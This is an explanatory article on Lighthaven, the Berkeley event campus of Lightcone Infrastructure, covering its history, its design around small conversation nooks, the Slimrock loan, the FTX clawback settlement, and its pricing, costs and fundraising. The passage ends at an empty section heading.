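# Lighthaven, the Berkeley event campus run by Lightcone Infrastructure

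## From an online forum to a campus in Berkeley

Lighthaven is a campus of old houses and gardens on Telegraph Avenue in Berkeley, California, within walking distance of the University of California. It used to be a hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, which the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure bought in November 2022 and spent about a year renovating. Lightcone now hosts conferences, training fellowships and residencies there. According to its entry on LessWrong, the campus is for events "focused on improving humanity's long-term trajectory", and many of those events concern the risks of artificial intelligence. Lightcone also takes ordinary bookings.

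Lightcone grew out of the team behind LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better and who worried about what advanced AI might do to the world. The community that formed around LessWrong and related blogs is called "rationalist". It overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Oliver Habryka, who had earlier run the first EA Global, the EA movement's main conference, has led LessWrong since about 2017. His team revived the forum and added a sister site for technical research, the AI Alignment Forum. For most of that time the team was not a separate legal entity and worked under the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that taught workshops on reasoning. On Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure* page, where he sought donations,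 Habryka announced a separate charity and said many of the staff would move to it with him.

In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising post for Lightcone Infrastructure from late 2024, Habryka explains why a team of web developers began working on physical spaces. The team regularly interviewed LessWrong users about what held back their work. By 2021, more and more of them said they struggled to find collaborators and to get detailed feedback from people who understood the problem. Another website feature would do little to help with either. The interviews are weak evidence about what researchers need in ordinary times, because they followed a year of pandemic lockdown, when almost anyone would have said they missed having colleagues. Habryka saw an opportunity because people were about to start meeting again, and someone could give them better places to do it.

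### The Lightcone Offices

The team's first attempt was the Lightcone Offices, a set of rented rooms in downtown Berkeley that it opened in August 2021 for people working on AI risk and related causes. Three small organizations, FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured, had their main offices there. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people used the rooms in total, including guests and partygoers. Each month it paid $70,000 in rent, about $35,000 for food and drink and about $5,000 for contractors. Including staff time, the offices cost roughly $1.4 million a year.

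Lightcone closed the offices on March 24, 2023. It already owned the Rose Garden Inn and had meant to move the office there. Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace explained the closure in messages to the members, which they later made public.

Habryka reasoned that an office makes an existing community more productive, so its value depends on whether that community is doing good. He had assumed that effective altruists, rationalists and alignment researchers were roughly on track to solve the most important problems, and that "pouring gas into this existing engine" was therefore one of the best things anyone could do. He no longer trusted that community to do good. The crypto exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, had collapsed in November 2022. Habryka thought FTX was extreme in scale but not very different in kind from the wider community, where he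 saw the same loose relationship to honesty and the same readiness to justify aggressive plans by their expected results. He also thought the community's ideas had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had probably brought dangerous AI closer.

Habryka had some of these doubts before FTX collapsed. In a list he wrote in October 2022, he said he suspected that a large share of "alignment research" was really an effort to make the field look legitimate. Promising researchers had told him that they thought more clearly once they got away from Berkeley, where he was about to open a campus. He thought the offices had reinforced a social hierarchy he did not believe in. He had also given in to pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward, which he called "probably a terrible mistake". He added that he might just dislike watching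 his social world become more professional, and that the whole list might be a rationalization of that feeling.

Pace's complaints were about offices in general, and in hindsight they read like an argument for Lighthaven. Running an office means promising people a basic resource and then staying out of their way, which leaves little room to experiment. Lightcone had also committed to people before it knew them, hosting fellows for two and a half months when a four-day workshop might have shown which of them to support. Pace thought the members did little for each other. Few new collaborations began there except between people with a long shared history. Pace wanted "an ongoing festival with lots of events and workshops and retreats", perhaps with a small office attached.

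Habryka returned to building for this community, as he had said he might, without settling the question that had made him stop. In late 2024 he still thought the harms of his "extended social cluster" were comparable in size to its benefits and was unsure whether its overall effect was good or bad, though he argued that Lightcone had done a good deal to reduce the harms. A venue for hire fits that view better than a standing office does. When the campus opened, a staff member said they would happily trade with people of any worldview, and that shared views mattered mostly in deciding whom to subsidize.

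### Converting the inn

According to the City of Berkeley's *General Plan Redesignation and Rezone of The Rose Garden Inn* (2020), the inn began as a bed and breakfast in the 1970s and became a hotel and restaurant in the 1990s. It had 40 guestrooms in five buildings on three parcels. Two of the houses are city landmarks, the John Albert Marshall Houses, which Berkeley Heritage dates to 1900 and about 1903. The previous owner had wanted a bigger hotel, and JLL's brochure for the 2021 sale, *Rose Garden Inn*, advertised permission for 17 more rooms. The inn was badly run down, and during the pandemic rooms had gone for as little as $70 a night.

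Lightcone paid $16.5 million for the property and began repairing it. The people who had built LessWrong managed the construction themselves. Habryka hires about one person a year and chooses generalists because he believes most cognitive skills carry over from one job to another. He thinks the renovation vindicated that belief. A core team of seven now runs both the forum and the campus.

Habryka puts the cost at about $6 million. He has also given a total of $7 million to $8 million, which includes $1.2 million for a building next door. The work went over budget because the water and mold damage was much more extensive than he had expected. He says the final cost was at around the 85th percentile of his estimates, meaning he had expected roughly a one-in-seven chance of spending that much or more. The campus is also quite specialized, and he expects that most buyers would turn it back into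 a standard hotel and discard most of the improvements.

On September 30, 2023, Lightcone Infrastructure announced that the renovation was finished and that anyone could apply to book. It listed seven buildings:

| Building | Bedrooms | Other space |
|---|---|---|
| Atrium | 7 | Upstairs common space |
| Bayes House | 9 | Sessions of up to 60 people; gardens for more than 200 |
| Cottage | 4 | None listed |
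| Den | 4 | 7 offices or event rooms |
| Extension | Up to 4 | 4 small rooms that can serve as bedrooms or session rooms; a session room for 60; a gym |
| Farmhouse | None listed | Common space, gardens and an outdoor bar |
| Guesthouse (a block away) | 10 | None listed |

That makes 34 bedrooms, or 38 with beds in all four of the Extension's small rooms. Without the Guesthouse, there are 24 to 28, compared with 40 in the original hotel. Lightcone gave up a good part of the hotel's sleeping space for meeting space.

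The size of the campus is less clear. In the same 2024 post, Habryka gives it as about 30,000 square feet in one place and 20,000 in another. The smaller number is close to the floor area of the old inn, which the Berkeley Zoning Adjustments Board's *Action Minutes* (2021) put at approximately 22,000 square feet. The board's figure of 31,000 was for the larger hotel that the previous owner hoped to build. JLL listed the land at 0.775 acres, or about 33,800 square feet. Habryka does not specify what his figures cover, so "30,000" might describe the grounds or the combined floor space of the inn, the Guesthouse and the building next door. For the indoor space of the original inn, 22,000 square feet is the best available figure.

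The announcement prompted a comparison with Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that an effective altruist charity had bought as a conference venue. The purchase had caused considerable anger when it became public in 2022. A commenter on the movement's forum asked whether there was any moral difference between the abbey and Lightcone's campus. One person replied that Lightcone had been open about its plans from early on, and that the abbey would have been received much better with the same openness. Another commenter doubted that there had ever been a consensus against the abbey, since a venue can be resold to recover part of the cost.

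### Nooks and hallways

Habryka had run many conferences before he designed a place to hold them, and his design starts from a complaint about the usual venues. At most conferences, people do their real talking in the hallways, where they generally have to stand and nothing limits the size of a group. Anyone passing can join, so a good conversation keeps growing until it has 20 or more people in it. By then one person is talking and the rest are listening, as they would in a lecture.

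Habryka wants conversations of two to six people, so Lighthaven has a very large number of nooks, which are small places to sit, indoors or in the garden. A nook stops being comfortable at around eight people, so when more turn up, some leave to start another conversation elsewhere, without anyone having to be rude. The nooks also have to balance giving each group some privacy against making it easy for visitors to find a particular person.

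Habryka credits much of this to the architect Christopher Alexander, and above all to *A Pattern Language*, the 1977 book in which Alexander and his colleagues set out 253 "patterns", each pairing a recurring problem in building with a solution. He recommends skimming it because it gets boring when read from front to back. He does not list the patterns he used, but some in the book closely resemble the nook. In "Alcoves", Alexander's team recommend small recesses at the edge of a common room, so that one or two people can withdraw without leaving the group. In "Small Meeting Rooms", they argue that people get less out of larger meetings.

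The nooks are meant for a single afternoon, but Habryka also plans for longer stays. He wants people on the campus for four lengths of time: a weekend at an event, several weeks on a fellowship, several months as a visiting fellow, and years as a permanent researcher. Each group should supply people for the next. He compares newcomers to a river and those who stay to the sediment that forms its shore. The plan applies Pace's advice about offices to the campus, starting with short visits and making long commitments only to people the hosts have come to know. At the end of 2024, Lightcone was concentrating on the two shorter stays and supported six people on the campus permanently.

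The campus is also meant to help the forum. Habryka thinks new LessWrong readers usually need three or four years of meeting people and discussing ideas before they become active contributors, if they ever do, and that much of this has to happen in person. If Lighthaven works, the writing on LessWrong and elsewhere should improve. In late 2024 he thought it would take another two or three years to tell.

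In the meantime, Lightcone could offer ratings. At conferences where it "managed to sneak in a question" about the venue, attendees gave Lighthaven a median score of 10 out of 10 and a mean of 9.4. Habryka adds that the organizers of every annual conference held there wanted to return the following year and that, as far as he knew, every client hoped to run more events on the campus.

These very good scores make it hard to believe that visitors were secretly unhappy with the place, but they are much weaker evidence for the theory behind it. Lightcone collected and reported the figures itself, without giving the number of conferences or replies. The organizers had picked the venue, and the people attending had chosen to spend a weekend there, many of them among friends. There is no score for the same conference in an ordinary hotel. Someone can also give a venue 10 out of 10 for reasons unrelated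 to the size of its conversations. In the testimonials that Lightcone published in 2023, guests praise the fluffy slippers, the math and science decorations, and the supplies that were always close to hand, though one does call the layout "good for thought".

Visitors from outside the community can come away with a different impression. In *Public hands*, an essay for the Oakland Review of Books, Thornton (2026) describes going to an event there with a friend who had proposed the trip as "anthropology", their private code for doing something disturbing. Thornton found soft-handed people with craft drinks, "having a really good time in the world they have created for themselves". Thornton objects to the guests, but their enjoyment is quite consistent with a 9.4.

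## The purchase, the loan and the FTX settlement

Lightcone borrowed the full price of the inn from Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company owned by Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and now funds a good deal of work on AI risk. FTX put up a deposit for the purchase and also gave Lightcone grants for general use. It went bankrupt a week after the sale, and the people who took over its affairs, known as the FTX estate, later sued to recover the deposit and the grants.

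In a complaint to the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware, the estate alleged that the FTX Foundation, the exchange's charitable arm, had been in talks throughout 2022 with CFAR, then Lightcone's legal parent, about buying the inn as a retreat center for effective altruists. The sale closed on or about November 4, 2022. FTX and its affiliates filed for bankruptcy on November 11 and 14, according to FTX (2024) in another of its lawsuits.

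### Tallinn's loan

Slimrock lent $20 million, of which $16.5 million paid for the inn and $3.5 million went toward the renovation. According to a LessWrong post from June 2026, the loan is interest-only at 5%, or $1 million a year. On those terms, the yearly payments don't reduce the $20 million Lightcone owes.

Banks normally lend less than a commercial property costs so that they can recover their money if its value falls. Slimrock lent 21% more than the price. Someone who saw the company's name in the county's property records asked on LessWrong, in *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*, why Lightcone had not gone to a more ordinary lender, but nobody replied. Lightcone probably went to Slimrock partly because the loan was so large. Habryka also found it hard to borrow against the building next door, because banks regard Lightcone as an unusual kind of organization. The person who posted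 the question also found Slimrock on a list of FTX's creditors, which may mean only that it had money on the exchange.

A deed of trust, the usual form of mortgage in California, secures the loan. The borrower keeps the property but gives a third party the power to sell it if the payments stop. Under the state's ordinary rules, Slimrock would first have to record a notice of default and give Lightcone about three months to catch up. It could then have the campus auctioned without going to court. Slimrock would take what it was owed from the proceeds, and anything left would go to other creditors and then to the owner. Slimrock could also bid with the debt instead of cash, so if nobody offered more than Lightcone owed, it would probably end up with the campus. The deed comes with an "assignment of rents", which lets Slimrock collect the campus's rental income after a default.

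Habryka has said that missing the payments would leave Lightcone with "something close to bankruptcy". The lender has been flexible so far and agreed to postpone the payment due in November 2024.

### What the estate wanted back

A bankrupt company usually cannot pay everyone it owes. In a clawback, American law allows its estate to cancel some of the payments it made before the bankruptcy and share the recovered money among the creditors. In another FTX case, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware quoted the central rule, that a trustee "may avoid any transfer" ("avoid" means undo).

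The rule covers payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy if the company meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got too little in return. Gifts are especially vulnerable because a donor gets nothing back that creditors could use. A recipient who acted in good faith can keep the money only to the extent that it gave something of value in exchange. A charity can therefore lose a clawback case without having done anything wrong, and having spent the money on good causes is not a defense in itself. Such a payment is legally called a "fraudulent transfer", where "fraudulent" refers to the company that paid.

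The estate filed its complaint on May 13, 2024, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). It sued CFAR, two Lightcone companies and the FTX Foundation itself. The total was $4.9 million, as reported in Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024), and all of the payments dated from 2022:

| Date in 2022 | Payment | Amount |
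|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Grant to CFAR | $2 million |
| July 13 and August 18 | Two payments of $500,000 to a title company, as a deposit on the inn | $1 million |
| October 3 | Grant for "General Support for Lightcone", in ten transfers | $1.5 million |
| July 8 and September 20 | Two other transfers | About $0.4 million |

The last amount is the total minus the others. Protos describes the deposit as an additional $1 million, but the figures are consistent only if the $4.9 million includes it. FTX made 14 wire transfers after the March grant. Two were for the deposit and ten for the October grant, which leaves two for the two remaining dates. Without the deposit, the total is $3.9 million, close to the $4 million in grants that Habryka says Lightcone received.

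The estate alleged that FTX had meant the deposit on the inn as a loan, to be repaid once the financing closed, and that the estate's records showed no repayment. It also alleged that CFAR had used "a material portion" of the October grant to fund Lightcone and to buy and renovate the inn. It made the second allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove.

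### Lightcone's defense

Habryka replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that Lightcone had never had the $1 million deposit, because FTX sent it straight to the company handling the sale. That company was due to return it around the time FTX collapsed. It tried to reach North Dimension, the FTX affiliate that had sent the money, and got no answer. After a few weeks it asked Lightcone for help, and Lightcone passed on the contact details it had. Habryka believed the company still had the money in 2024 and was frustrated that the estate had not collected it.

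This is consistent with the estate's records, which would show no repayment if the money had never come back. The loan also makes Habryka's account believable, because Slimrock's money covered the full price and left nothing for the deposit to pay for. In his late 2024 fundraising post for Lightcone Infrastructure, he wrote that FTX "never gave us money directly for Lighthaven". FTX did put up $1 million to help secure the purchase, so the statement is true only because the money never reached Lightcone and, by his account, did not go toward the price.

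The grants are harder to separate from the campus. Habryka said Lightcone had spent almost all of the money by the time FTX collapsed, mostly on the Lightcone Offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. But the last $1.5 million arrived only 39 days before the bankruptcy. Even at $8 million a year, his figure for Lightcone before it shrank in 2023, it would have spent only about $850,000 in that time. The rest may have been committed under contracts, since he also described the money as "spent or committed". He also said that Lightcone ran out of money in early 2023, once it had paid its outstanding renovation bills.

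By his account, the renovation cost about $3 million beyond what the loan covered and the price of the building next door. Most of that came from two other funders: Open Philanthropy, then the largest grantmaker in effective altruism, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process that Tallinn mainly funds. He may well be right about which grants paid for what, but a grant for general support frees up other money, so FTX's grants probably made the renovation easier to afford even if none of that money was spent on it.

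The estate also accused CFAR of ignoring its approaches for months in 2023 and of answering only after the estate filed a motion in October to force disclosure. Habryka admitted that he did not answer some of the messages. Everyone he consulted had told him to get a lawyer first, and he spent several months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers. He recalled that nearly all of them advised him to wait, because it was unclear whether the estate could settle yet and the estate would use anything he said against him. He now thinks this was "kind of a mistake" and that a lawyer's advice is generally a bad excuse for immoral behavior, though he does not feel very guilty about it.

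A forum commenter asked why Habryka had not returned the FTX money, as Effective Ventures, the charity behind several of the movement's best-known organizations, had done. Habryka had told the forum in *habryka's quick takes* that Effective Ventures' American branch had asked the court to approve a settlement returning all $22.5 million it received from FTX in 2022. He guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. He had asked Open Philanthropy for money to repay FTX's creditors and been turned down, and when he asked SFF, he got barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts. He said he would probably have returned the money if Lightcone had been able to.

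Habryka thinks the law is "kind of broken" for nonprofits. A 1998 act protects some donations by individuals from clawbacks, and he wishes it also covered gifts from companies and foundations. Another commenter pointed out that this would not have helped Lightcone much, because the act does not protect gifts from a donor who set out to defraud creditors. The same commenter doubted that charities deserved full protection, since a charity has at least got some use out of the money for its mission, while the victims of the fraud have got nothing. This seems right to me, but it supports sharing the loss rather than making the charity bear all of it.

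### The settlement

Before the FTX estate sued, Lightcone had offered it about $700,000, out of roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. The estate rejected the offer without a counteroffer. In June 2024 the two sides agreed to give the defendants more time to respond to the complaint, and by late that year they had settled for $1.7 million. Because they settled, no court decided whether FTX's money had helped buy the inn or whether Lightcone had to return it.

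The FTX estate got more than twice what Lightcone had first offered, but only about 35% of its claim. Habryka says Lightcone gave back around half of what it had received from FTX and spent another 15% on legal fees. The settlement was closer to 44% of the $3.9 million in grants, and 15% of that total is nearly $600,000. Habryka spent most of his energy that year on the defense.

Tallinn and SFF's parent organization provided the $1.7 million as an advance on donations Tallinn might make later. A changing group of advisers recommends how much SFF applicants should each get. When they recommend a gift to Lightcone, Tallinn now expects to pay only half of his share and count the other half toward the advance. He will stop withholding money once the total reaches $1.29 million.

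If the advisers recommended that Tallinn give Lightcone $400,000, Lightcone would get $200,000, and the other $200,000 would reduce the amount still to be withheld from $1.29 million to $1.09 million. Clearing the whole amount at this rate would take $2.58 million in recommended gifts. Tallinn chose $1.29 million instead of $1.7 million because he thought it was fairer, so about $410,000 of the settlement was in effect a gift.

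This arrangement is easier on Lightcone than an ordinary loan because it has no fixed payments. If SFF recommends no money for Lightcone, nothing is withheld. But the arrangement also halves the money Lightcone can expect from its most important remaining institutional donor, and it will last for years unless SFF's recommendations are large.

### Who owns the campus

Habryka once said that a company of Tallinn's owned "100% of the equity in Lighthaven", and that the property was therefore not really at risk. The June 2026 post instead gives the owner as Lighthaven LLC, which belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure.

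The court papers support the second account, at least on legal title. The estate named Lightcone Rose Garden LLC as the buyer in 2022, and Protos identified CFAR as that company's owner. Lightcone Infrastructure could hardly have bought a hotel under its own name at the time. Habryka said in 2024 that the new charity had "so far never done anything", and that the most real thing about it was the $50 he had put in its bank account. Most likely, ownership of the campus passed from CFAR to Lightcone when the two separated, and the property company either changed its name or was replaced by a new one.

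Habryka's remark makes more sense as a description of who would get the money from a sale. Lightcone owns the campus, but Tallinn's company, Slimrock, has the first claim on it. If the campus is worth $20 million or less, Lightcone has no equity in it, because the debt to Slimrock takes up the whole value. Someone who won a lawsuit against Lightcone would then gain little by seizing the campus.

Tallinn is Lightcone's lender and one of its main donors, and he helped pay for its settlement with FTX. Lightcone relies on his funding and on his willingness to wait for repayment.

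### Was it worth buying?

In late 2024 someone asked Habryka whether Lighthaven was still cheaper than the old offices, counting setup costs. He counted about $3 million in renovation spending that neither the loan nor the building next door accounted for, and about $1.5 million in operating losses. The Lightcone Offices would have cost about $2 million over the same period, so by this estimate the campus had cost roughly $2.5 million more.

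The calculation depends heavily on the property's value. Habryka valued it at $20 million, which exactly offsets the loan. He thought most buyers would want an ordinary hotel and offer about $15 million, but that someone else could probably run it as a venue for weddings and corporate events. At $15 million, the extra cost would be $7.5 million. He also expected to recover some of the money through rising property prices, and he left out the settlement, which is more a cost of having taken FTX's grants.

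His "honest guess" was that Lighthaven would have made sense even without FTX, judging by how it turned out. But he did not think anyone would have paid for it in advance. Without FTX, there would not have been "remotely enough risk appetite", and he thought the project could easily have gone much worse.

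## How the venue earns and spends its money

FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and Habryka expected Lighthaven to lose about $1 million a year, which donors would cover. Rental demand was higher than he expected, and by 2025 customers were paying almost 90% of the campus's costs. Donors still had to pay the rest, and at the end of that year Habryka warned that he would sell the campus if they gave too little.

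### Setting a price

When the campus opened in 2023, Lightcone Infrastructure quoted $100 to $250 per person per day for conferences and retreats, and $25 to $75 per person for parties. At those rates, a two-day conference for 100 people would cost $20,000 to $50,000. Meals from the default caterer cost another $20 to $50 each. Groups whose work Lightcone thought was good for the world could get large discounts or pay nothing. Lightcone also told customers that it used "some price discrimination" and might charge them more than the listed rates if their best alternative was much more expensive.

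By 2024, Lightcone had a pricing rule for organizations it already knew. The organizer named the most they would pay before preferring their next best option, and Lightcone estimated its marginal cost, meaning the expenses that hosting the event would add. The price was halfway between these two amounts.

Suppose an event costs Lightcone $20,000 to host and the organizer would pay up to $40,000. The price is $30,000. Lightcone takes in $10,000 more than it spends, and the organizer pays $10,000 less than the venue is worth to them, so the two sides share the $20,000 surplus equally.

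These numbers match the average that Lightcone Infrastructure reported in late 2024, when organizers valued their events at about twice the marginal cost. In the example, an organizer pays $30,000 for a venue worth $40,000 to them, or 1.33 times the price. A year later, Habryka multiplied his projection of $3.1 million in event revenue by 1.33 and got about $4.12 million, which was more than the $3.6 million the campus cost. Lightcone Infrastructure argued that anyone who thought the organizations that used Lighthaven were worth funding should therefore think the campus was worth funding if it cost less than the $4.12 million.

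The idea is that giving a charity a venue it values at $40,000 does it as much good as giving it $40,000 in cash. That holds only if the charity values the venue correctly and reports that value honestly, but understating the value lowers the price. An organizer who would pay up to $40,000 but reports only $36,000 is charged $28,000, which saves $2,000, or half the understatement. If many organizers do this, the campus is worth more than Habryka's estimate. He also says that many organizers raised their valuations after the event.

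Donated money can cause the opposite error, where a client's stated maximum price is more than the venue is worth to it. A charity with a $40,000 grant for a conference may say it would pay up to $40,000 because that is what it has, even if a $25,000 hotel would have done nearly as well.

The 1.33 is also an average from organizations that already had a relationship with Lightcone, and Habryka applies it to every booking. A company that rents the campus at the full rate might value it at barely more than it pays. But groups that pay nothing add nothing to revenue, so the calculation assigns no value to their events. Habryka calls his estimates "terrible" and says they miss 95% of the complexity.

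Even so, the estimate could be a good deal too high without changing the answer. The campus took in $3.2 million in 2025, so it would pass his test if it was worth 1.13 times what customers paid. Under the pricing rule, customers would have to value their events at only about 1.3 times the marginal cost. The bigger problem is that $3.6 million may not be the full cost.

### Income and costs

These are Habryka's figures, in millions of dollars. For 2025 he gave only total costs, so that year's upkeep is the total minus the interest.

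| | 2024 | 2025, projected | 2025, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Interest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Revenue | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Shortfall | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

He had expected upkeep of $0.8 million and revenue of $1 million in 2024. Both came in $0.8 million higher, so the shortfall matched his plan. For 2025 he expected revenue to grow and upkeep to stay flat, because he saw a lot of waste to cut and had paid some one-time bills. Revenue was $0.6 million above his projection, but upkeep was $1 million above his projection.

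The pricing rule helps explain how the venue could lose money in its busiest year. In the example above, the event costs $20,000 to run and is priced at $30,000, which leaves $10,000 for fixed costs such as interest and property tax. If all of the 2025 revenue had divided this way, about $1.07 million would have been left for fixed costs, enough to cover the interest but not the property tax as well. The change from 2024 fits the rule fairly well, since each extra dollar of revenue came with about 71 cents of extra upkeep, and the rule implies 67.

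Habryka gave donors a breakdown of the $1.6 million he expected to spend on upkeep in 2025:

| Item | Budget |
|---|---|
| Porters and cleaners | $320,000 |
| Property tax | $300,000 |
| Operations and sales | $240,000 |
| Repair and maintenance staff | $200,000 |
| Utilities and internet | $180,000 |
| Rent on an additional property | $180,000 |
| Food and maintenance supplies | $180,000 |

He thinks Lighthaven costs much more per square foot than a low-margin hotel like the old Rose Garden Inn, but much less than a dedicated conference center.

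This list excludes the core staff, who also run LessWrong. Habryka budgeted another $1.4 million for six of them and guessed that they would spend 65% of their time on LessWrong. The 2025 result probably excludes them too, because he reports a separate $1.7 million for Lightcone's other projects, about what the core salaries, web hosting, software and accounting would cost.

If they had spent all of the remaining 35% of their time on the campus, its cost would have risen by $490,000 to $4.09 million, just under the $4.12 million limit, and the shortfall would have been almost $0.9 million. The true cost is lower, because they spent part of 2025 on other work, including the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI. But the campus passes Habryka's test by much less than his figures suggest.

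Lighthaven also benefits from cheap borrowing, since Lightcone pays 5% interest. *Lighthaven DC*, a feasibility study for a similar campus in Washington that was posted on LessWrong in June 2026, assumes that a philanthropist might now lend at 8%. At that rate, Lightcone's interest would be $1.6 million a year, and the campus would fail the test even with staff time left out.

### Late interest and a tax refund

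The $1 million of interest that Slimrock let Lightcone postpone in November 2024 was due the following March, so Lightcone had to make two payments in 2025. As a fallback, it planned to borrow against the building next door, which is worth about $1 million and has no mortgage, but lenders offered poor rates. In mid-2025, grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, another effective altruist funder, let Lightcone make the late payment without a loan.

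The building was therefore still available as collateral at the end of 2025. Habryka estimated that a mortgage on it would cost about $70,000 a year in interest. The lender's conditions would also limit how Lightcone could use the building, which he thought would reduce Lighthaven's income by $30,000 to $50,000 a year.

A property tax exemption would help more. Lightcone pays about $300,000 a year in property tax and applied for an exemption around the second half of 2024. Such applications seem to take two or three years. If this one succeeds, Lightcone will get back the tax it paid while waiting. The shortfall for 2025 would then shrink to about $100,000, which Habryka counts as basically breaking even.

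The tax may also explain why *Lighthaven DC* gives a smaller shortfall for the same year. It puts the operating profit at roughly $850,000, which is $150,000 less than the interest payment. Habryka's shortfall is $250,000 larger, which is close to the tax bill, so *Lighthaven DC* may have left the tax out.

### The largest customer leaves

In 2025 MATS, a training fellowship for AI safety researchers, booked Lighthaven for a total of five months and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of the venue's revenue. In December, Lightcone Infrastructure told donors that MATS was moving to its own space for its summer program, almost certainly the 2026 one. Habryka gave the year as 2025, but that summer was already over.

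Habryka thinks the move will raise revenue in the long run because MATS paid less per day than almost any other program. Assuming nobody else used the campus during MATS's five months there, MATS brought in about $240,000 a month, and other customers brought in about $290,000 a month during the rest of the year. But a fellowship fills weekdays for months at a time, and Habryka did not expect to find the many smaller bookings needed to replace it within 2026. He predicted $100,000 to $200,000 more revenue than in 2025, a smaller increase than he had hoped for.

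According to *Lighthaven DC*, the company that runs the campus projected $3.5 million in revenue for 2026, about what it would earn by filling all 12 months at the higher rate of $290,000 a month. The study forecast that this would cover the interest in full, which would require $250,000 of extra revenue to produce $150,000 of extra profit. At the margins the pricing rule implies, it would produce only about $83,000, so the new customers would have to pay considerably more than the old ones. According to the study, autumn bookings were still sparse in June.

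Lighthaven has little room to add weekend bookings. A staff member who checked one year's calendar found only 11 of the 52 weekends unbooked. They expected most new revenue to come from higher prices, as customers competed for dates, and from clients who could afford to pay more.

One commenter on the fundraising post thought Lightcone should charge its regular customers more straight away. The commenter called splitting the surplus "very nice and gentlemanly", but argued that those customers would lose their whole share if Lightcone went bankrupt and sold the campus. Habryka estimated that they got about $1.07 million more value from the venue in 2025 than they paid for, so charging them a little under 40% of that surplus on top of what they paid would have closed the gap.

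This is a good argument against running the venue at a loss for customers who can pay. It is weaker for the charities, because their donors would be paying instead of Lightcone's, and these are often the same people. Charging organizers the full maximum they name would also make the pricing rule harder to use, because they would save a whole dollar, instead of 50 cents, for each dollar they leave off.

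### Who stopped giving

Lightcone spent $3.1 million of donations in 2025: $0.4 million on the venue's shortfall, $1 million on the late interest and $1.7 million on LessWrong and other projects. The campus therefore used about 45% of the donations in a year when, according to Habryka, it came "pretty close to breaking even".

Three institutions had provided most of Lightcone's funding before 2023: FTX, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. FTX had collapsed, and SFF was withholding half of what it would otherwise have given. SFF's strict conflict-of-interest rules also prevent about half of its advisers from recommending money for Lightcone, often because they are friends of the staff. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari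 Tuna.

Habryka attributes the loss of Open Philanthropy's funding to concerns about reputation. Lightcone Infrastructure told donors in 2024 that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund it, and that Open Philanthropy seemed to be avoiding anything that might embarrass Moskovitz. Habryka understood the policy to rule out organizations that did almost any "rationality community building", even as a small part of their work. A year later he wrote that Coefficient Giving still appeared to have "some kind of blacklist".

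Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, says Open Philanthropy never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone because Good Ventures had already decided to leave "this broad space". Rose was unsure what Open Philanthropy would have decided. The two accounts are compatible, because a foundation that leaves a field stops funding everyone in it. Rose doesn't say why Good Ventures left, which Habryka's explanation would address.

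Habryka also says the people who used to evaluate Lightcone for these funders still think it is highly cost-effective. Rose supports this for LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which he considers "strongly positive". He has no strong view on Lightcone's other projects, and says only that an evaluation of Lighthaven should count its revenue as well as its costs. His endorsement therefore does little to help someone decide whether to pay for the campus.

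Donors cannot fund Lighthaven and LessWrong separately. One commenter would have recommended Lighthaven without reservation but doubted that LessWrong was better than independent blogs, and wished Lightcone would split up. Mikhail Samin, who advised against donating, pointed out that running LessWrong costs much less than Lightcone spends. Habryka says he has no real way to let a donor fund only one project, because the same generalists work on everything.

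### Asking the public

Individual donors kept Lightcone running in 2023, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each. In late 2024, Lightcone asked its users for $3 million and raised just over $2 million. A donor known as Drethelin gave the first $150,000, and Lightcone named a garden after them. Lightcone initially offered donors a plaque on a bench for $1,000, then doubled the price when it began to run out of benches.

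The second appeal, in December 2025, was more urgent, as Lightcone Infrastructure had less than a month's money in the bank. Habryka set out what different amounts would mean for 2026:

- **Under $1.4 million:** Lightcone would probably shut down and start selling Lighthaven. He would find a home for the writing on LessWrong but did not expect to run the site on a much smaller budget.
- **$1.4 million:** it could just survive, after taking out a mortgage on the building next door.
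- **$2 million:** it could carry on as before, and probably add one major project and one or two staff.

He was aiming for $3 million. Selling the campus would end its losses but probably raise little beyond what Lightcone owes Slimrock.

SFF offered to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million in donations, up to $325,000. The appeal also spread through blogs that Lightcone's users read. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*, Scott Alexander reminded readers that anyone who had attended the blog's Berkeley meetups had been a guest at Lighthaven. He called donating to Lightcone a rare chance to support both an effective altruist charity and a pillar of the local community.

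By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's main donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155 toward a goal of $2 million. Lightcone had raised at least that much, because it also takes large gifts of cryptocurrency and other assets directly. The total had passed the $1.4 million that Habryka had said Lightcone needed to survive, and the campus stayed open. In August, Lightcone still listed the appeal as its official fundraiser. It had started both of its big appeals near the end of the year, when it could tell donors how the venue had done.

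## Conferences, residencies and disputes over guests

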